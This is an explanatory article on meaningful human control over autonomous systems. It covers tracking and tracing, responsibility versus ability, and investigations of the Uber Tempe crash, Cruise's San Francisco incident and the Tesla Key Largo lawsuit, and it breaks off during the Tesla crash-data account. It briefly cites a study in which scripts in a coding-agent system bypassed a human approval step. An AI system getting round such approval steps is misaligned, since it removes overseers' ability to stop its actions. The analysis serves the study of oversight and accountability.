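# Evidence of meaningful human control over autonomous systems after harmful failures

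## What meaningful human control is and what could show it

Meaningful human control means that people control a system well enough for its behavior to respond to their reasons and for someone to be held fairly responsible for what it does. The term applies to systems that carry out tasks with little or no human help, such as a car that steers itself, a program that decides insurance claims or a weapon that selects its own targets. Most writing on the subject is about how to design such systems so that people stay in charge of them, but the idea also matters after a failure. When an automated system has killed someone, or caused them to lose a job or their savings, investigators and courts ask whether any person was in control of it, and they have to answer from whatever evidence survives.

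According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), accountability is clear when people can prove that they met their reasonable duties of control at the critical stage, and it breaks down when they have given up control altogether. But someone still has to decide what those duties were. The person under suspicion may also lack access to the proof, since a safety driver or a claims reviewer seldom owns the system's logs. These are the time-stamped records that the system makes automatically of what it sensed, decided or did, and of what people did to it.

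### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began in the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit that works for public scrutiny of weapons, reports that it coined the words "meaningful human control over individual attacks" in response to British policy. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 military doctrine note described an aircraft that fired based on its own sensor data as only a small technical step away, and possibly legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that "human control" alone promised too little, because a human always sets some parameters of a mission. It asked for adequate information about the target and the likely effects, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the people who assess the information and carry out the attack.

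Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) says that a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is part of the process but does not control it. The civilian equivalent is nominal review, in which a person formally approves a decision but has no real chance of changing the outcome.

The same briefing discusses a weapon already in service, an artillery shell with sensors that search an area for a pattern such as the heat of an engine. The commander chooses the area and the time, and the shell then strikes the first object that fits the pattern, which might be a tractor or a school bus. The commander exercises control through decisions made beforehand, and that control comes in degrees. Article 36 reasoned that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation mean less control.

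Article 36 deliberately left "meaningful" undefined so that states could negotiate its meaning, and the weapons talks were still going on in 2026. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, observed that people had begun to use "meaningful human control" without "over individual attacks", which made it unclear what they wanted humans to control. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, examines the concept in automated driving and healthcare and finds that it still gives engineers too little explicit guidance. Anyone reconstructing an accident needs to specify what was under human control, because a person can have full control over the decision to switch a system on but none over what it does forty seconds later.

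### Tracking and tracing

The most widely used definition comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* extends an existing theory of when people are responsible for their own actions to actions they carry out through machines. It sets two necessary conditions. Under *tracking*, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Under *tracing*, the system's conduct must lead back to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its conduct.

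A drunk driver illustrates both tracking and tracing. While the driver is drunk, the car does not respond properly to good reasons for braking, such as a child in the road, so tracking fails. The driver is still responsible, because responsibility traces back to an earlier moment when they were sober, knew they would be driving, and chose to drink. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

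Tracking is hard to prove because it is a claim about what would have happened under other conditions. A system that tracks properly would register children if they were near the target, would not register them if they were absent, and would behave differently if the commander's reasons changed. A good past record does not establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but researchers found that it did so by detecting snow in the background. To find out whether a system tracked the right thing, investigators therefore need the log of the day and either test results or a reconstruction with the conditions varied.

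Tracing requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know a system's limits but assume that its users will answer for how they use it, while the users accept that responsibility but do not know the limits. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, nobody then has meaningful control, even though everyone may have acted in good faith. The conditions also leave open whose reasons should count. A car might follow the written traffic code, local custom or its owner's habits, so two people who agree on every fact of a crash can still disagree about whether tracking failed. Control does not guarantee good conduct either, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions and is plainly culpable.

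### Matching responsibility to control

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned the philosophy into properties that engineers can check. One of them is an ordering, which they take from earlier work on human-machine systems:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they had the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they were able to control. That ability depends on skill, information, tools and time. A person in a car without a steering wheel lacks the tools to control it, and a driver warned at the last second lacks the time. A manager who merely signs off on a hiring program's recommendations has the authority to make the final decision but little ability to control it.

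A person may have very little time to take control. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites measurements in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 55 metres in 2 seconds and more than 700 metres in 26. A rule that the driver must always be ready to take over makes the driver responsible in name, but whether the driver could have met that responsibility depends on the time available.

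Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, in principle, predict what those machines will do, so nobody can fairly hold them responsible. On this view, society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

That argument is weaker than it seems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remark that people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. Similarly, a company that puts a machine into service knowing that it cannot predict the machine's behaviour has made a decision it can answer for. This reply fails only when nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm that followed. Besides learning, opacity or complexity alone can create responsibility gaps, according to later work summarised by Calvert and colleagues. These include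 cases where citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decision.

The other warning is that the wrong person will get the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame and so protects the technology, despite having had little control over it. Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers reported human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse,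 but objects that the coverage left out the layout of the control room and the managers who had put up with faulty filters for weeks.

An investigator cannot know in advance which of these warnings applies. In either case, the investigator could settle the question with evidence of who could have changed the outcome, when, and what that person knew at the time.

### Developer, deployer and operator

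Three roles recur in these cases. The developer is the organisation that designs and builds the system. The deployer puts it to use and sets conditions such as where it runs, how many people supervise it and how long they have for each decision. The operator is the person who drives or supervises the system, or approves its actions, at the time. Aviation rules often call an airline an operator, but here the airline is a deployer and its pilots are the operators. One company can be both developer and deployer.

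The roles depend on one another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a pilot has a duty to check the aircraft before flying it but has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work no pilot can repeat. If the pilot did everything the role required, responsibility may lie with the designers, who have their own duty to make such checks possible.

### Five questions, and the records that could answer them

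There is no agreed test for meaningful human control, but published accounts overlap enough to yield a working list of questions. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, require accurate information, timely action with a capacity to intervene, and accountability afterwards. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add authority and ability. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a study of AI programs that write software, treats authority, access to information, tools and time as separate requirements, any of which can be missing while the others are present. The five questions below combine these accounts, and no single author sets them out in this form.

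| Question | Records that could answer it | What a "no" might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone have the **authority** to intervene? | Procedures, job descriptions, access permissions, contracts between developer and deployer | The system carried on after a reviewer had rejected its output |
| Did they have the **information** to see the need? | Logs of alerts, copies of what the screen displayed, training files | The log contains a hazard that never reached the operator's display |
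| Did they have the **time**? | Time stamps in the system log, staffing rosters, caseloads | The warning came a second before impact, or each case got a few seconds of review |
| Did they have the **means**? | Design documents, hazard analyses, test results, logs of steering, braking or stop commands | A stop command existed but had no effect |
| Did they **use** them? | Recordings of the operator, logs of human inputs, override rates | The operator was looking elsewhere, or approved everything |

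If a person had the authority, information, time and means to intervene and did nothing, it is fair to scrutinize that person's conduct. If one of these was missing, investigators have to examine whoever was responsible for providing it. That might be a developer that left out an alert or a deployer that set an impossible caseload. Operators who cause their own incapacity, such as drunk drivers, are an exception.

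Documents alone cannot show whether a person has the authority to stop an action. Jarmak recommends testing an approval step by having someone reject an action and checking whether it stops. Jarmak's own approval queue failed this test because missing components let scripts bypass the step where they should have waited for a person. Jarmak also cites a 2022 survey in which Ben Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers, and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. Jarmak adds that this does not mean every form of review fails. A programmer who can read the exact change, run the tests and delay the release is far better placed than a driver with two seconds to react.

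Each kind of record has weaknesses. A system log can establish the order of events to a fraction of a second, but an entry that reads "approved" proves only that someone clicked, not what they were thinking. A camera pointed at the operator records where they looked, which is only a rough guide to their attention. Training files prove only that somebody gave a course. Safety documentation consists of the hazard analyses, test results, procedures, training records and approvals that people write to show that a system is safe to use. Most of it dates from before the failure. It is often the best evidence of what the developer expected the operator to do, but it is poor evidence that any operator could do it.

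The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that human reviewers change or reject, looks like a direct measure of control and is easy to misread. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they reject by mistake. Then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

If reviewers never override a correct decision, an override rate of 1% could mean that the system errs in 1% of cases and reviewers catch every error, or that it errs in 10% of cases and reviewers catch one error in ten. To tell these apart, an investigator needs an independent estimate of the system's error rate, for instance from appeals or a fresh review of a sample. Knowing how long reviewers spent on each case also helps.

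Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want organisations to log human decisions about design, policy and use, so that anyone can trace a harmful outcome back to the choices behind it. Organisations usually record less than this. Automatic logs mostly cover the machine and its operator. Decisions such as cutting a second supervisor or switching off an alarm are more likely to be in emails and minutes, which outsiders see only if someone compels the company to produce them. Some laws now require companies to keep certain logs.

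### Kinds of proceeding

The type of legal proceeding determines who can compel that evidence and how much of it is enough. In a criminal trial, where the state seeks to punish, the prosecutor must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt and usually has to prove something about the defendant's state of mind, such as intention, recklessness or serious negligence. In a civil suit, an injured party seeking compensation ordinarily has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some civil liability requires only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal guilt typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An acquittal therefore does not establish that the defendant lacked control, and a civil court that hears the same evidence may still find against them. Civil courts can also divide fault among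 several parties, in many American states by percentage, and the parties can use the court to obtain one another's internal records.

Regulators can fine a company, order a recall or withdraw a licence. They generally have to prove that a rule was broken, and the standard of proof varies with the law but is usually lower than the criminal one. A missing procedure can be a breach even when nobody can say which person caused the loss. Many of these cases settle, so no court tests the evidence.

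A safety investigation is an official inquiry meant to find causes and prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and some road crashes, states a "probable cause" and makes recommendations. It can list the developer's design, the deployer's supervision and the operator's conduct together without deciding who should pay damages or go to prison. American law bars litigants from using the Board's own reports in civil suits for damages over the accident, but the facts its investigators gathered can still reach the court.

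## The Uber test car in Tempe: the operator convicted, the company not charged

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software, so Uber was both developer and deployer. Uber paid the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to a crime, but prosecutors never charged Uber.

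Few automated-vehicle crashes are as well documented as this one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's log of the whole trip, video of the operator and Uber's internal safety files. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses these records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash and Uber's decisions in the preceding months.

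### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 miles an hour (71 km/h, or roughly 20 metres a second), just under the speed limit. In the table, the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds are the NTSB's, and the others are calculated from the speeds in the log.

| Seconds before impact | Approximate distance | What the log recorded |
|---|---|---|
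| 5.6 | 107 m | Radar detects Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 99 m | Lidar (a laser scanner) detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 80 to 50 m | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object; at 3.9 seconds (74 m) the software predicts a vehicle moving along the next lane |
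| 2.6 | 48 m | Bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | under 4 m | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
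| 0.02 | about 35 cm | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, and the log contains no sensor or system fault. The weakness was in how the software predicted movement. It predicted an object's path from its classification and past positions, but discarded the past positions whenever the classification changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to keep to their lanes. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling along the next lane. Uber had not included jaywalking among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. The software could still have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never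 classified her as one.

Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. The suppression began whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or a faster increase in braking than the software allowed. During that second, the software could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over, but no sound or light alerted the operator that the second had begun. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. If hard braking could only reduce the severity of the impact, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

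Removing the delay would not have been enough, because Uber also capped the rate at which braking could build up at 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, but the software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The alert came too late to prevent the collision. It sounded when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg and travelling at about 40 miles an hour. At that speed, the car needed about 18 metres to stop on that road, even under full braking. The fastest takeovers in the measurements that Calvert and colleagues cite took 2 seconds, ten times as long as the alert allowed. Vasquez had looked up before the alert sounded, about one second before impact. The car was then about 18 metres from Herzberg and needed about 20 to stop, even if Vasquez had braked instantly. She braked 0.7 seconds after the collision.

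An operator who was watching the road would not have needed the alert. The NTSB found that nothing blocked the view of Herzberg from the moment the radar first detected her. Counting from that moment, an attentive operator had 3.5 seconds to start braking and still stop in time. The car was then leaving a curve, where drivers seldom look beyond their own lane, so the NTSB also counted from when the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact. From there, the operator had 1.9 seconds to start braking. The NTSB summarized this as 2 to 4 seconds.

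### What each record proved

The vehicle log showed the order of events and that the software had behaved as Uber designed it. Uber supplied the log, but Volvo's factory-fitted modules had separately recorded the car's movements, and the NTSB found that the two sets of data agreed. This check covered only the car's motion, not the software's classifications and predictions, which came from Uber's system alone.

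A camera facing Vasquez showed that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road, during her first lap of the route. Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet on which operators made notes about the system, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had played a television show without interruption from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip.

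The streaming records prove that the television show *The Voice* was playing, and the video proves that Vasquez was looking down, but the phone was out of the camera's view, so neither establishes what she was looking at. Her lawyers said in court that while the show was playing, she was looking at the messaging app Uber's employees used, Fox News reported. She was not watching the road in either case, so the difference matters little to whether she was in control. It could affect how much she was to blame, although Uber's rules forbade operators to use phones while driving.

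The video of the road also misleadingly makes the crash look almost unavoidable, because Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators visited the road at the same time of night and found that they could see much further than the footage suggested. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet (194 metres). The officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and looking for the stand-in, so the test shows that there was enough light to see her from that distance, but not that a driver at normal speed would have noticed her.

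Uber's files showed how the company had staffed its test cars, which sensor data could not. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet, gave both jobs to one person and used the change to put more cars on the road. Vasquez had started her training as the note-taker and began training to work alone on 25 October. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made note-taking simpler, but the remaining operator still had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. Vasquez also had no colleague in the car who might have seen Herzberg or objected to the phone.

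Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an obvious interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash with a dummy and found that a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed sharply. By December 2018 Uber had solved both problems by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

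Uber had cameras that could have caught operators using their phones, but managers seldom looked at the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's footage. Uber could not document how often it checked footage, because it recorded only the checks that uncovered a violation.

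Uber's self-driving division had no one dedicated to assessing the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, did it alongside other duties. The division had no formal safety plan and no safety management system, which is a set of standing procedures, common in aviation, for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Its rules required drug tests before hiring and after crashes, but Vasquez never took one, even after Herzberg died.

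The training files may be the most damaging evidence against the company. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators said they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Uber knew about the hazard, built software that could not anticipate it, and relied on the operator to compensate. When Uber later ran the crash through its September 2018 software, the program identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

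The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state did not require companies to submit an application or safety plan if their test cars had a person inside.

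### Who answered in court

The local prosecutor, in Maricopa County, had a conflict of interest because the office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The office passed the decision on charges to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. An outsider cannot tell whether Polk thought Uber's conduct was not serious enough to be a crime or that the evidence would not prove one. The NTSB adopted its report more than eight months after the letter.

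Polk also warned in the letter that the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". With Uber cleared, the conflict of interest no longer existed and the case went back to Maricopa County. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Tempe police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable".

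Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction was for an "undesignated felony", which a court can later reduce to a misdemeanour. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's.

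No civil jury ruled on Uber's conduct either. The company settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Meyer (2019). The most detailed public findings about its conduct therefore come from the NTSB, which does not assign blame.

### Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone

Much of this case fits Elish's account of an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure. Uber's software could not account for jaywalkers and was designed to delay braking, and its alert came too late for anyone to act on. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's automatic braking and removed the second operator. Each of these decisions made Herzberg's safety depend more on Vasquez, the only person a court punished.

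*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article published by the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It treats the car as Level 3 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, meaning that the car drives and the human must take over when prompted. If that had been Vasquez's job, the case against her would have been very weak, since the prompt came a fifth of a second before impact. But Uber's procedures required her to watch the road at all times, with her hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Because she was supposed to be watching the road rather than waiting for a prompt, she had seconds to respond.

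The evidence on authority, information, time and means also counts against Vasquez. She could take control at any moment by steering, braking or pressing a knob. She had a clear view of Herzberg and enough time to stop, and the brakes worked. Her training had covered jaywalkers, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired or impaired. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who were watching their instruments but drew the wrong conclusion from them, Vasquez was not looking at the road.

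Vasquez's best defence concerns her ability to do the job. Uber asked her to watch, for hours at a time, a machine that rarely needed her to intervene. The research that the NTSB reviewed consistently finds that people are very bad at this and get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that responsibility should not exceed ability, and Uber's written requirement to stay alert could not give her the ability to do so.

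That defence would be strong for an operator whose mind had wandered, but it is much weaker for Vasquez, who set up a phone before leaving the garage and looked down for a third of the journey. The NTSB described her behaviour both as a typical effect of complacency and as deliberate. Some punishment was fair, and in that sense she was not a moral crumple zone.

Her guilt does not explain why nobody else was held responsible for the crash. She had at most a few seconds to save Herzberg, whereas Uber's managers had months to restore a second operator, review the camera footage or find a way to keep the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on. They also had the relevant information, since Uber's files recorded operators using phones and its training covered jaywalkers. Tracing, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the term, leads to those managers as well as to Vasquez. It is harder to say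 whether their failures amounted to a crime under Arizona law, and Polk's letter does not help answer that question.

### Cruise in San Francisco, with nobody in the car

In October 2023 another self-driving car seriously injured a pedestrian, and this time there was no operator to charge. A human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the light, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and fled. The taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran over the woman and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived. Cruise later explained that the car had classified the collision as a side impact. Its sensors had also failed to detect her beneath it.

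Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 people. According to the report, an engineer posted a message to colleagues at 3:45 the next morning saying that the car had moved with the woman under it. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging by the time Cruise began briefing officials that day. In notes from a meeting to prepare for one briefing, a company lawyer called the movement the "biggest issue candidly".

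Cruise's staff nevertheless decided not to raise the dragging. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed it, let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. In three of the briefings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. One of these was with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day. But it left the dragging out of the written report it filed that day, which had to describe events after the crash, and out of another report ten days after the crash. Its press officers kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately.

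The closest equivalents to an operator were Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona, who monitored accidents. According to notes from Cruise's interviews, one of them saw the woman thrown onto the car's hood and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two only after Cruise's mass layoffs. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing it of concealing the dragging. General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off almost a quarter of its staff (Fortune, 2024). NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*). In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, but agreed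 to defer the prosecution for three years. Cruise admitted the charge, paid a $500,000 criminal fine and promised a safety compliance programme with annual reports to prosecutors, who can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The law firm, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, had acknowledged that its findings might change and that it had not interviewed the regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors'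 own.

Because nobody was in the driver's seat, responsibility fell on Cruise, but both fines were for what the company had left out of its reports. The main consequence for the driving software was a safety recall. Prosecutors would have had no basis for their charge if Cruise had described the dragging in its first written report, even though the woman's injuries would have been the same.

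## The Tesla crash in Key Largo: withheld data and a divided verdict

On the night of 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran a stop sign on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into a couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had bent down to pick up his phone. A civil jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, whereas the Tempe case ended in the operator's guilty plea.

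Tesla was the developer and McGee, who owned the car, was the operator. No separate company acted as deployer, so it was unclear who should decide which roads were suitable for Autopilot, or what should happen to a driver who kept ignoring its warnings. Tesla's manual left those decisions to McGee, but Tesla could have built them into its software. Much of the lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, was about whether Tesla should have done so.

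### What Autopilot left to the driver

Autopilot combined cruise control, which adjusted the car's speed to the traffic ahead, with Autosteer, which kept it in its lane. It was a Level 2 system, meaning the driver always had to watch the road and be ready to act. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what the two sides agreed on before the trial.

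Cruise control was limited to 45 miles an hour on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane country road for most of its length. McGee pressed the accelerator and brought the car up to 62 (100 km/h, or about 28 metres a second) while Autosteer kept steering. The dashboard displayed a message 66 seconds before the crash that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds and about 46 metres before impact, with a visual alert but no stated reason. That was too late for even the fastest takeovers that Calvert and colleagues cite.

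McGee drove the road regularly and knew the junction was there without an alert. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of it from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or about 11 seconds away at that speed. "I wasn't looking," he told the emergency operator. He later testified that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash, and that he had known it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign.

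But McGee also testified that he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. He knew he was accountable but was wrong about part of what the car could do, so he had only half of the understanding that tracing requires.

### The case against Tesla

The claims that reached the jury rested on strict liability, so the plaintiffs had to prove that the car was defective and that the defect helped cause their injuries, but not that Tesla had been careless. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under one, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and failing to use that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. Under both tests, jurors must judge the car by the technology available when the company made it.

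The plaintiffs argued, first, that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee turn it on anyway. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) replied that only one car on sale in 2019, a Cadillac, used geofencing, which limits a feature to approved locations. Unlike Autopilot, the Cadillac's system was designed for hands-free driving. Tesla added that its own system followed lane markings and did not depend on maps. This last point is less convincing, because the software could already tell that the car was not on a highway and had limited cruise control to 45 miles an hour for that reason.

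The evidence on driver monitoring was more damaging. Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by checking that their hands were on the wheel. If they ignored its warnings too often, it locked them out, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He frequently got round the lockouts by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the night of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's records contained all this, but the company did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

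Tesla pointed out that its sensors had detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, and argued that this proved he was in control. The same fact supports the plaintiffs, since it shows that a man groping for a phone on the floor could pass the test for attention. A camera could have shown where he was looking, as Uber's did with Vasquez, but Tesla objected that only four cars used one for this purpose in 2019.

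The plaintiffs also made a weaker claim, that the car should have warned McGee or braked by itself. Tesla said that no 2019 car could have prevented the crash at that speed, because emergency braking systems then reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. It added that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused dangerous false alarms. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore, conceded that he had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on.

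At the trial, the plaintiffs used Tesla's allegedly misleading marketing as evidence of what an ordinary buyer would expect, not as a separate claim. They also claimed that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. A Tesla video had stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", although Tesla had staged parts of it and one car crashed during filming. In 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the radar would make the car brake for anything dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship". However, McGee did not believe that Musk's statements had influenced his purchase, and there was no evidence that he had seen the video. A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

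Causation was the difficulty for all these claims. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot, as other drivers had crashed at the same junction. One of them, Mary Cummings, thought the changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because they would have suspended McGee from Autopilot by that day. Her argument is more specific than the claim that Autopilot made him complacent, and it depends on his recorded strikeouts rather than guesses about his state of mind.

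### Where the crash data went

After a serious crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packs its data into a file called a snapshot, compresses it and sends it to Tesla over the mobile network. Tesla's servers then unpack the file and store its parts. Tesla can use these to make an "augmented" video, which overlays the camera footage with what the car's software detected and was trying to do. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 14 April 2025) traces what happened to the snapshot from McGee's car.

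The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and video in May 2023. Tesla produced footage from the front camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it had no snapshot. It had searched its servers using the identification numbers for the car's computer and the trip, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any further logs and augmented video that existed. Tesla told the court that May that it had no more log data.

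The Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and both sides inspected them together that October. Tesla extracted more log data but still no snapshot. The plaintiffs then turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who was known for recovering data from wrecked Teslas. According to a Washington Post account quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*, he opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory on his laptop and found the data within minutes, marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash; it had been on the company's servers for more than five years.

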